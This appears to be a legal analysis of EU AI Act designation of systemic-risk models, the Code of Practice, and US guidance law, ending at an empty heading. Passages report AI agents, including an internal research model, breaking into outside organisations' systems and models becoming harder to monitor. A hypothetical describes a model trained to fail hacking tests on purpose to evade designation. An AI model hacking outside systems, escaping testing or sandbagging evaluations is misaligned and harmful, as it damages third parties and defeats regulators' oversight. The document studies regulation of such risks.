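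It could also ask why the Commission had picked this model. Ten thousand business users is not a high figure for a successful AI product, so other models below the computing threshold presumably exceed it too. If the Commission did not designate those models, it would need an objective reason for treating them differently. Because it has published no weights for the Annex XIII factors, it could usually find one, such as the number of tools the model can use. But it would have to give that reason in the decision. After the *Intel* judgments, the Commission would struggle to introduce it for the first time in court.

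#### Deadlines

Under the EU treaties, a provider has about two months to ask the General Court to annul its designation. If it waits the six months until it can ask the Commission for a reassessment, it will have missed that deadline. It will also have lost the chance to argue that the designation was wrong from the start, since only new reasons count in a reassessment.

Meanwhile, a provider whose model the European Commission designates under the AI Act has to comply, and the Guidelines give it no period in which to do so. By contrast, ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox had until the end of November to comply after their designations under the Digital Services Act, according to Stanciuc. The Commission did promise in 2025 to give "particular consideration" to companies that were about to release their first model with systemic risk. A newly designated provider could argue that it is in much the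 same position, but the promise was about the start of the new regime in August 2025.

### When a rival's rebuttal succeeds

Suppose two companies train models using 2 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^25 operations, and the models get similar benchmark scores. Both companies notify the Commission and argue that their models are not among the most advanced. The Commission accepts one company's argument and rejects the other's.

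The refused company must first find out how the Commission treated its rival. Under Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information. If the rival's model is missing from the list despite its size, the company can guess what the Commission decided. The Guidelines give it no right to see that decision, because they promise a company access only to its own file. If it went to court, it could ask the judges to order the Commission to produce the decision.

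Once it knows the facts, the company has a much better case than the provider designated for its reach. The Commission has announced a method for these decisions, both models fall under it, and the company can compare the results. The company wouldn't need to show that it relied on the Guidelines, since it would be arguing equal treatment.

The Commission could point to the difference in computation. It wrote in paragraph 39 that it would consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, and 2 × 10^25 is further above it than 1.8 × 10^25. But the gap is small, and the Commission accepts estimates with a 30 per cent margin of error, so the rival's model could easily have used more computation.

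A better defence might be that the decisions came at different times. The level that counts as high-impact moves, because the European Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. As the best models improve, a model with given abilities falls further behind them, so the later company should normally find it easier to get an exemption. The defence is therefore stronger if the rival's decision came second. If the rival succeeded in March and the company failed in October with an equally capable model, the timing makes the refusal harder to explain. The Commission would then have to rely on its other reason for moving the level, that "risks evolve", and say which risk had changed.

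The Commission might also have accepted the rival's argument because of the rival's safeguards. That would contradict paragraph 40, but it would not necessarily help the company. EU courts do not let anyone claim a benefit just because someone else received it unlawfully. The company would need to argue that the Act allows exemptions based on safeguards and that the Commission had adopted a more generous policy in practice. The Commission's Guidelines would be the main evidence against this argument.

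If the company won, the court would annul the refusal and the Commission would have to decide again. The Commission could exempt the company, give a better explanation for treating the two models differently, or take away the rival's exemption. Under paragraph 42, it can reverse an acceptance if the facts change substantially or if the provider gave it incomplete or misleading information. If neither applies, it can still designate the rival's model under Annex XIII. Either way, the company would have spent a good deal of money on litigation and would still be regulated, along with its rival.

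The company must carry out its Article 55 duties throughout the dispute. If the Commission rejects its argument, those duties apply from the moment the model acquired high-impact capabilities. The rival had the same duties until the Commission told it that it was exempt.

### Does the Act reach models that a company never releases?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's report on the incident found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role (Eliška Andrš, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, 2026). By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and people were asking whether the AI Act even covered models that escape from testing (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*,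 2026). The Commission was still questioning both companies about safety incidents in late November (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

The question matters for designation because the Commission can designate only general-purpose AI models, and the Act's definition of these excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity.

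According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, these definitions taken together make a company's duties depend on releasing the model. On this view, the legislature had finished products in mind and left a gap for powerful models still inside the laboratory. Andrš disagrees, writing that companies "cannot assume that what stays in-house stays out of scope". She points out that AI companies already use their systems heavily in AI research, so a model may have large effects without going on sale.

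The European Commission gives Andrš some support in the Guidelines by interpreting "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, in which the model acquires its general abilities. Anything the provider develops from that run, before or after release, is part of the same model. The provider has to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the lifecycle.

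An internal research model could therefore fall under the Act even if it was never released. If OpenAI had built it from the same pre-training run as a model it already sold in the EU, the Commission could treat the two as a single model that was already on the market. This reading is sensible, because a company could otherwise avoid its duties by describing its most dangerous version as an experiment.

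It doesn't settle the matter for a model from a new pre-training run that the company has never released in any form. The European Commission covers some of these models by counting a company's use of a model for an internal process as placing it on the market if the process is "essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or affects the rights of people in the EU. This might well cover a model that writes the software for a company's commercial products, but probably not one that runs only in a test environment. If a model escaped the test environment and stole personal data, it would have affected people's rights, but hardly because the company was using it for an internal process.

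It is uncertain whether a court would uphold the internal-use clause. To supply something normally means to give it to somebody else, and a company that only uses its own model internally has not obviously supplied it to anyone. The Commission would answer that customers benefit from the model through the finished product. But the dispute is about what the Act means, so the Commission could not win it by showing that it followed its Guidelines. If the Commission applied the clause to a laboratory, the laboratory could challenge the clause as unlawful, as the pipe makers were allowed to do with the fining guidelines.

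A laboratory could also invoke the clause if the Commission designated a purely experimental model that supported no product and affected nobody's rights, arguing that the Commission had gone beyond its published position. The Commission would reply that it had only given examples and had reserved a case-by-case assessment. The laboratory would do better to start with the Act's exclusion for research before release, which the Commission has no power to waive.

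Unreleased models might affect how released models are treated. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced models", and the Commission does not specify in the Guidelines whether these include models that only their developers have used. If they do, a company contesting its status could argue that its released model is well behind the best ones, including those in its competitors' laboratories. It would struggle to prove this, because its competitors would hold most of the evidence. The AI Office might have some of it, but must keep it confidential.

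## Does the Code of Practice limit what the Commission can do to those who sign it?

A company that signs the whole General-Purpose AI Code of Practice makes twelve commitments. The Commission makes only a few promises in return, which are in its Guidelines rather than the Code. The promises give a signatory some protection when the Commission enforces the AI Act's duties, but very little when it decides which models have the extra duties for systemic risk.

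### Whose document is it?

An institution limits its own discretion only through its own act, which is a problem for anyone who wants to hold the Commission to the Code. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes of practice, but others can write them. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the European Commission credits this one to 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups. The Commission also writes that it "received" the final version, which suggests that it sees the Code as someone else's work.

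The Commission came closer to adopting the Code as its own on 1 August 2025, when it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the finding made the Code an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. The Board is a separate body, so its assessment can't limit the Commission's discretion. The Commission's own opinion is an act of the institution, but it is about whether the Code covers the Act's duties, and the Commission did not say in it how it would decide future cases. The Commission and the Board also continue to monitor the Code and could change their view of it.

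The Commission can approve a code by implementing act, which would give the code general validity across the EU. The code would then bind the Commission as law. In August 2025, the Commission issued only an opinion on the Code of Practice.

The Commission announces how it will treat signatories only in the Guidelines. A signatory in a dispute would need to cite the Guidelines for the Commission's promise, the adequacy opinion for the claim that the Code covers the duty in question, and the Code itself to show that it had done what the experts asked.

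### What does the Commission promise signatories?

The most useful promise is in paragraph 94 of the Guidelines. For providers that adhere to an adequate code, the European Commission "will focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence". This comes close to meeting the conditions for self-limitation, because the Commission made the promise itself, to a whole category of companies, about a matter within its discretion. But the word "focus" leaves it free to look at other things too.

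Suppose a signatory releases a new version of a model that has already been through a full risk assessment. Under the Code, the signatory doesn't have to hire outside evaluators if the new version is similar to the old one and no riskier. It applies this exception correctly, but the Commission fines it for not hiring them. The signatory would argue that it had followed the Code, which the Commission had found adequate, and that the Commission had promised to monitor adherence. The Commission would answer that the Act requires adequate evaluation, whatever the experts who drafted the Code wrote. The Commission might win, but it would first have to explain why a measure it had accepted in general was not enough in this case, and it would have to apply the same reasoning to other signatories.

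The signatory could also point to paragraph 114, where the Commission says it plans to take into account that external evaluation is still developing. That plan covers all providers, whether or not they signed the Code.

#### No presumption of conformity

In paragraph 100, the Commission describes a code as a temporary tool until harmonised standards are ready. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means the Commission must initially assume that the company complies with the duties the standard covers. Following the Code only gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies.

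Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* warns that the Code "does not provide legal certainty" because adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, the Commission had told companies that signing would bring more legal certainty. Both could be true, since the Commission was comparing signatories with companies that demonstrate compliance in other ways and have even less certainty.

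Signatories may also find it hard to prove that they adhered to the code. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI*, the final version has more general principles and less detail on risk frameworks than earlier drafts. In Commitment 8, for example, signatories promise to allocate "appropriate" resources to managing risk and to promote a healthy risk culture. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a company has a healthy risk culture.

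*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission's digital department in October 2026, interprets Commitment 8 by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, as a lawyer would interpret a statute. It also provides a checklist for dividing responsibility for risk within a company. A signatory that had worked through the checklist would be well placed to defend its division of responsibilities if the AI Office later criticised it. But the signatory might have to show that the report gives the Commission's official view, and the Commission has not announced that it will apply the checklist.

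#### Trust and smaller fines

The Commission also writes that signatories will "benefit from increased trust". No court could enforce that.

In paragraph 96 of the Guidelines, the Commission writes that it "may" treat commitments under the Code as a mitigating factor when it sets fines, depending on the circumstances. Article 101 of the Act is firmer and says the Commission "shall" take such commitments into account. A signatory could therefore challenge a fine if the Commission had ignored its commitments, and would do better to cite the Act than the Guidelines. It couldn't demand any particular reduction. The Guidelines contain no percentages, unlike the Commission's leniency notice, which the pipe makers could rely on.

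A company can sign only some chapters of the Code, but then it can't use its signature to demonstrate compliance with the obligations covered by the others. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025, so it couldn't cite its signature in a dispute about copyright. If a signatory breaks one of its commitments, the Commission still has to show that it broke the Act before fining it. The signatory loses its easiest way of demonstrating compliance, but it may be able to do so by other means.

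#### Companies that don't sign

In paragraph 95, the Commission expects providers that have not signed the Code to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the measures in the Code, which in effect makes the Code a standard for these providers too. It warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing.

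A company that didn't sign could hardly complain about extra questions, since the Commission has given an objective reason for asking them, which is that it knows less about the company. The company would have a better complaint if it answered the questions and the Commission then found its safeguards inadequate after accepting identical ones from a signatory. By that point, the Commission would need some other reason to treat the two differently.

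### Why does the Code matter less for designation?

The experts wrote the Code to help companies meet their duties, but the Commission decides in a designation whether a company's model has those duties. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission's opinion confirmed that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, which contain the duties. The opinion does not cover Articles 51 and 52, under which the Commission designates models. In paragraph 10 of the Guidelines, the Commission likewise explains that the Guidelines concern the scope of the obligations and that codes contain measures for complying with them.

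Designation also makes no difference to most of the companies with the heaviest commitments under the Code. In *From Code to Compliance*, Soder and Prović (2025) divide the Code into a baseline tier for all providers and a safety and security tier for models with systemic risk. The largest models are already in the second tier because they exceed the computing threshold of 10^25 operations. Companies with a model below that threshold do have something to lose from designation. Such a company may have signed only the chapters on transparency and copyright, though paragraph 97 allows it to volunteer for the systemic-risk commitments too.

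Could it cite anything in the safety and security chapter against a designation?

#### A risk that is not on the list

The experts specified four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Suppose millions of teenagers become dependent on a companion chatbot and their mental health suffers, so the Commission designates the model behind it. The provider objects that this risk is not one of the four.

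This argument would fail because the list is only a minimum. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health. Even a complete list would not have helped the provider much, because outside experts wrote it and the Commission cannot narrow the Act's definition of systemic risk by finding a code adequate. That definition expressly covers public health.

The experts' description of the features that make a risk systemic might help the provider more. One feature is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the provider could argue that a much weaker chatbot would make teenagers just as dependent. But that requirement comes from the Act's own definition, so a company that never signed the Code could make the same argument.

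#### A model like one already assessed

The Code's lighter treatment of similar models looks more promising for a provider. A signatory can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if the signatory foresees no materially different risks, the model scores no higher on simple benchmarks, and the signatory knows of no other difference that would make the model more dangerous. A provider with a small model might argue that once the Commission has accepted this comparison under the Code, it can't designate the small model as a systemic risk.

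But the comparison would probably hurt the provider's case. The signatory assessed the reference model under the Code because that model had systemic-risk status. If the provider showed that its small model closely resembles the reference model, it would come close to conceding that the small model has equivalent capabilities, which is a ground for designation under Article 51. Showing that the small model is far weaker would help the provider, but that is an ordinary argument about capabilities, which it could make without the Code.

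The signatory also decides for itself whether the exception applies and tells the AI Office. If the AI Office doesn't object, its silence is not the kind of precise assurance that creates a legitimate expectation.

#### A danger that the provider has under control

Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 operations to train a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The company voluntarily signs up to the safety and security chapter, restricts who can use the model for hacking, and sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on the model, and nobody objects. Six months later, the Commission designates the model under Annex XIII because of its hacking ability.

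The company would probably lose a challenge, even though it had followed measures that the Commission had found adequate for managing this danger. Article 51 is about a model's capabilities and impact, and a model remains dangerous even when the company has the danger under control. The Commission takes this view in the Guidelines when a provider tries to rebut the status of a model above the threshold, and the same reasoning applies below it. The Commission had also never approved this company's safeguards, only found the Code adequate in general.

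Volunteering may even have made the designation more likely. The company's report would contain test results that the Commission would otherwise have had to request, and the Commission has not promised in the Guidelines to ignore such evidence when considering a designation. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company just below the threshold not to volunteer, which would discourage the early cooperation the AI Office says it wants.

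The company's signature would become more useful after the designation. The duties under Article 55 begin when the Commission informs the company of the designation, and the company would already be carrying out most of them. If the AI Office then objected to its safeguards, the company could rely on the promises in paragraphs 94 and 96, like any other signatory.

### What has the Commission done since August 2026?

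The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, thinks the requests show that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way. This fits paragraph 95 of the Guidelines, but leaves little room for a company that wants to comply in a quite different way.

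Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, explained the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model once the public is using it. It also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, some of which had ignored informal questions on the subject. If a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send another, and fine the company if it ignores that one too.

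Signatories make commitments on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The Commission could therefore ask a signatory all of Virkkunen's safety questions and still be doing what it had promised, which was to monitor adherence to the code.

#### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code in 2025. After their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, the Commission at first dealt with the two companies largely through informal contact. According to Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office.

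The Commission's tone sharpened in September. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that a Commission spokesman told providers on 11 September to "get their house in order" and added that in extreme cases it could recall a model. At that point the Commission had not said whether it had sent either company a formal request.

Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that by 12 October, Virkkunen had confirmed that the Commission had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms for information. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found them insufficient.

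In November the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. Citing a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, Stanciuc (2026) wrote on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

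#### Did it matter who had signed?

It's hard to tell whether signing the Code spared any provider a formal request from the Commission. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers had received no request in August because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. She did not mention the Code. Signatories probably talk to the AI Office more than other companies do, since they have to send it safety frameworks and model reports, so signing may have helped some of them avoid a request. But a company that kept in close touch without signing might have avoided one too.

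Meta refused to sign, so it would make a good comparison, but it did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it. Neither did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Mistral, which had all signed. The leading Chinese developers were not among the first signatories, and by October some Chinese firms had received formal requests, as had OpenAI and Anthropic. Any advantage that signing gave OpenAI and Anthropic in August did not last once the AI Office was unhappy with their documents.

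Uuk reports that in November The Future Society and other groups wrote to EU leaders asking for full enforcement of both the Act and the Code. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to check computation and test results itself. Such checks would be compatible with the promise in paragraph 94, because the Commission can hardly monitor adherence without checking whether companies' declarations are true.

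#### Could the Code protect them in an investigation?

OpenAI and Anthropic could not use paragraph 94 to stop an investigation, because asking whether they assessed the risks of their models, secured them and reported incidents properly amounts to asking whether they kept their commitments. Their better defence is to argue that the Act does not cover models in internal testing. The Code cannot settle that dispute, but it counts slightly against them because signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. However, breaking a commitment does not automatically breach the Act.

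Signatories could make more use of paragraph 94 at the end of an investigation, if the Commission tried to fine them for lacking a safeguard that the Code does not require.

A company might get firmer protection under Article 93. Before the Commission orders a company to reduce a risk, it can hold a structured dialogue in which the company offers commitments. The Commission can make those commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The company would then have a formal decision about its own model, much like the decisions that protected companies in the Spanish tax case. But the decision would protect the company only against further action on the risk it covers, and the Commission could still designate another of the company's models.

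## Should guidance on designation be kept vague?

A regulator would usually do better to publish a definite presumption about designation and explain when it will depart from it. The European Commission wrote little about designation in its AI Guidelines. This gives it a real advantage, because no provider can accuse it of skipping a step it never listed. However, vague guidance removes only some of a firm's arguments in court, and it makes the regulator's everyday work harder.

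### What vagueness has going for it

If FSOC had published only the statutory factors and a promise to weigh them, the judge in MetLife's case could not have held that the council had abandoned its own assessment of vulnerability. FDA also did better in *Wages* on the points where its advice was noncommittal.

Firms can also design products to avoid designation under a precise test. Suppose a regulator announces that it will designate any AI model that completes at least 60 of the 100 tasks in a published hacking test. A company could train its model to fail a few tasks on purpose, release it with a score of 59, and separately sell a tool that restores the missing skill.

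Guidance also takes months to produce, because a regulator must draft it, consult on it and, in the EU, translate it. By the time it is published, the best models may all pass a test that only one of them could pass before, or may pose a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

Gaming and the slowness of guidance are weaker arguments for vagueness than the risk of annulment. If a threshold tracks the danger well, a company that stays below it has done what the regulator wanted. Gaming is a problem when the threshold is a poor measure of the danger, and then the regulator needs a power to designate models below it. The Commission already has that power under Article 51 of the AI Act, and it could explain how it will use the power without giving it up. The slowness of guidance is a reason to revise it often, which a regulator can do whether the guidance is precise or vague.

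### How firms and officials use guidance

The best evidence on what guidance does in practice comes from interviews. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* draws on Parrillo's interviews with 135 people about guidance in eight areas of US regulation. He conducted them between September 2016 and July 2017, and most lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Career agency officials made up 26 per cent of the interviewees, people from industry 48 per cent, and people from campaign groups and unions 19 per cent. He started with well-connected people at the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, and asked interviewees whom he should talk to next. Interviews like these are a good way to learn why people behave as they do, but they can't show how common the behaviour is. Nearly half the interviewees were experts on just two agencies, the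 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and FDA.

Critics had long complained that agencies follow guidance rigidly, as if it were law. Parrillo found that some do, mainly because other people want them to be consistent. Adam Kushner, a former head of civil enforcement at EPA, used to tell companies that even if they thought the agency's penalty policy was arbitrary, they would at least get "equal arbitrariness". A company that had already settled would object if a competitor got better terms. Coleen Klasmeier, who represents companies before FDA, found that they complained far more often about reviewers ignoring guidance than about reviewers following it too closely.

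Officials also worried that Congress or the press would accuse them of favouritism, and that one exception would lead many other companies to ask for the same. According to a former division director, staff at the federal Medicare agency believed that "saying 'no' to everybody is fair".

A regulator that designates AI models would face the same pressures even if its guidance were vague. Staff who have to treat twenty models consistently will settle on a working rule, and if the public guidance doesn't contain one, they will put it in an internal memorandum. FDA's "fatal flaw" memorandum of July 2021 looks like an example. Companies may then have to meet a precise test without knowing what it is.

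Companies need something to plan around, and often care more about getting an answer than about which answer they get. One of Parrillo's interviewees, a former product manager in consumer finance, said it drives business people in banks "crazy" when their lawyer consults the guidance and tells them "it depends". A senior environmental lawyer at a large company disliked even lenient guidance, because when EPA announced that some matter was a low priority for enforcement, other companies stopped complying and the lawyer could no longer tell colleagues that "rules are rules". In an AI company, somebody has to persuade the budget-holder to pay for outside evaluators before release, and a regulator's promise to consider all relevant factors won't help them much.

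Vagueness can hurt the regulator as well. In 2006 the Supreme Court left it unclear which waters the federal Clean Water Act covers. EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers responded the next year with guidance that left the status of large categories of property unclear until officials had examined the facts of each site. In an internal email in 2008, EPA's director of water enforcement wrote that the agency lacked "sufficient resources" to do this, which reduced oversight and made breaking the law more attractive. The guidance was only partly to blame, because the Court had caused much of the confusion. But a small AI regulator could easily have the same problem if it had to assess every popular model in full before it could tell which ones to worry about.

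#### Room for exceptions

Precise guidance can still be flexible. Parrillo recommends "principled flexibility", in which officials may depart from guidance if they write down their reasons, make them available to colleagues and firms, and treat later similar cases the same way. He found this hard for agencies to do because someone has to investigate each request, get a senior official to approve it and circulate the result. Busy agencies tend to refuse requests instead.

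These drawbacks matter much less for designation. An agency that handles thousands of permits can't explain each exception at length, but a regulator that designates a handful of firms a year already has to write a long decision about each one, as FSOC did for MetLife.

The Yale study *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* also suggests that agencies want consistency for different reasons. It associates guidance at the employment-discrimination agency with consistent readings of the law, at the workplace-safety agency with consistent inspections, and at the immigration agency with consistent decisions on applications. A designating regulator is most like the immigration agency because it uses discretion to decide cases about named parties. The study covers only three agencies and does not examine designation, but there is no obvious reason why officials would need less consistency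 when the decisions are larger.

### Does vagueness protect a regulator in court?

Vague guidance protects the regulator against claims that depend on the guidance. A US court can't find that an agency changed its position without explanation if the agency never took a position, and an EU court can't find that an institution limited its discretion by promising to consider everything.

A regulator with vague guidance must still follow the statute and give reasons for its decisions. FSOC could still have lost to MetLife if it had published none, because Judge Collyer's ruling on the costs of designation did not depend on the guidance.

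EU courts tend to look more closely at procedure when an institution has wide discretion. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a case about customs duty on an electron microscope, the Court of Justice held that an institution with discretion over complex technical questions must examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons. It thought these guarantees mattered even more because of that discretion. If the Commission told the General Court that its criteria for designation were open-ended, the judges would probably want to know in some detail how it had applied them.

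Vague guidance also deprives the regulator of a useful defence. A regulator that has followed a published method can show that it did not invent the test for a particular firm. Without a published method, it has to justify both the method and the result in every decision.

Vague guidance also protects a regulator in the United States less as it decides more cases. As Parrillo notes, an agency must explain a departure from its earlier decisions, whether or not it has published guidance. After ten designations, a firm's lawyers can compare ten explanations. The Commission has more freedom to depart from its past decisions, because the EU courts do not treat them as rules, but firms can still cite them to complain of unequal treatment.

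Vagueness helps most with the first few designations, when a regulator has the least experience and some caution is understandable. By the tenth designation, it ought to know what its test is.

### Why do US agencies hedge?

US agencies have a separate reason to avoid definite commitments, because a court may strike down guidance that fails the binding-norm test. Under the D.C. Circuit's decision in *General Electric Co. v. EPA* (2002), a document fails if it appears binding on its face or if the agency applies it as binding.

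The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987) shows that a court can strike down an agency's precise promise. FDA had told its inspectors that it would not act against manufacturers whose food contained no more than 20 parts per billion of certain chemicals. A consumer group challenged the limit. Although the limit placed no duty on manufacturers, the court struck it down because FDA had bound itself. A US regulator that promised never to designate a model scoring below 60 on a hacking test could face a similar challenge from a safety group.

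An agency's practice can hurt its case as much as its wording. In 1994 the same court struck down the Federal Communications Commission's schedule of fines, partly because the agency had applied it in more than 300 cases and departed from it in only eight. Firms and inspectors want consistency, but here it was evidence against the agency.

Vague criteria are not a reliable defence either. In *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit invalidated guidance that required staff to use a multifactor analysis, but an appeals court in Atlanta upheld a letter listing factors that mine-safety managers "should" consider. The outcome depends on how firmly the agency commits itself rather than how exactly it describes the test. An agency can make a vague list of factors compulsory, or it can use a precise number tentatively, by writing that it will ordinarily designate models that score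 above 60 but will listen to arguments against doing so.

Courts disagree on the test. According to *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, some appeals courts ask only whether guidance binds people outside the agency. The study proposes that judges consider, among other things, the audience for the guidance and how easily someone can contest it within the agency. Under that approach, a precise designation test would be fairly safe if firms had a real chance to argue against it.

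#### Disclaimers and bad faith

Agencies have learned to word guidance cautiously, which gives them most of the legal protection they need. Parrillo could find only one case in which an appeals court clearly struck down guidance solely because the agency applied it rigidly, and one more in which it arguably did. Eric Schaeffer, another former head of civil enforcement at EPA, told him that the agency's lawyers know to add "boilerplate" denying that guidance is mandatory, and that this would usually satisfy a court. Officials may still follow the guidance closely.

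Robert Anthony argued in an influential 1992 article that agencies often reserved discretion on paper so that they could "have things both ways", pressing firms to obey while telling judges that they had bound nobody. He thought agencies that want to bind the public should make legislative rules.

Parrillo agrees that firms often have little choice about following guidance, but he rejects the charge of bad faith. He attributes the pressure mostly to statutes, such as those that require a firm to get the agency's approval before selling a product. His explanation is convincing, although more than two-thirds of his interviewees were serving officials (35) or former ones (58), and few people would readily admit to having coerced companies in bad faith. Industry lawyers gave him much the same account, which makes it easier to believe.

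ACUS revised its advice after Parrillo's research. In Recommendation 2017-5, quoted in *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, ACUS accepts that guidance may bind junior officials if their superiors can depart from it, and advises agencies to give people a fair chance to argue for other lawful approaches.

For designation, this means the people at the top who decide must be willing to hear the argument themselves. The advice does not require them to publish a vague test.

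### The European problem of legal form

The Commission is not subject to the binding-norm test, so it has less reason to keep its guidance vague. But it must put its rules in the right kind of legal act, which it failed to do when it set supervisory fees for Meta and TikTok.

Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms pay the Commission an annual supervisory fee based partly on their average number of monthly users. The Commission set out a common method for counting users in the decisions that fixed each platform's fee for 2023. In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* and *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court annulled those decisions. It held that the method was an essential part of setting the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it by delegated act.

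The court did not question the platforms' duty to pay. It left the effects of the decisions in place for up to twelve months after its judgments became final, so that the Commission could put the method into the proper form.

The Commission should be careful about a similar problem with AI models. Suppose it published guidelines that gave models 40 points for benchmark results, 30 for users and 30 for autonomy, and designated every model that scored more than 70. A provider could argue that the Commission had specified the Annex XIII criteria in guidelines when it should have done so by delegated act.

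The provider would not be certain to win. The Digital Services Act expressly provides for delegated acts on how to calculate fees, whereas the Commission is generally free to explain how it will use its discretion. A formula that decided every case would be at much greater risk than one the Commission used as a starting point. The fee rulings are therefore a reason to put a decisive formula in a delegated act, not a reason to avoid precision. They also suggest that a provider might win without immediately escaping its duties.

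### Can a regulator avoid the problem by publishing nothing?

The US government tried something close to this on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, the order called for a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on their ability to carry out and defend against cyberattacks. It also called for a voluntary framework under which the government and selected partners could have up to 30 days' access to such a model before its release.

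By its own terms, the order does not authorise a licensing requirement. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 later that month at the government's request. The Center considers the framework "voluntary" in name only.

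Officials finished the framework around 1 August and discussed it with more than ten AI companies at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish it. In mid-October, the public still did not know which models it covered or who had access to it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September. The government's letter of 30 October lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, all withheld. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes one of them as a seven-page document titled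 "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government's reasons for withholding the 30 records include national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential communications.

Keeping the government's hacking tests secret is easy to defend. If they were published, companies could train their models on the answers, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worried the government most. These reasons don't justify hiding the rule on which models are covered. It seems right, as a writer for Tech Policy Press suggests, to keep the benchmarks classified but publish a computing or capability threshold, so that developers know whether they face a review.

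#### What the companies don't know

Even the companies at the meeting may not have learned much about who is covered. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and that people familiar with it warned that companies and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations had predicted in June that defining a covered model would be the hardest part of the order to carry out. Because the test is vague and the document containing it is secret, companies face the disadvantages of both vagueness and secrecy.

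Companies may not even know how long to wait. In a discussion published by AEI, a Washington think tank, one speaker pointed out that the order does not specify whether the 30 days are calendar or business days. Thirty business days is six weeks, and the extra time matters a good deal to a company planning a launch.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objects that the companies that have read the framework are the large ones. American developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, mostly did not see it. The framework exempts them for now, which limits what they lose. But a small company with a closed model has no such assurance, and may not learn that it is covered until an official contacts it.

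#### Is secrecy legally safer?

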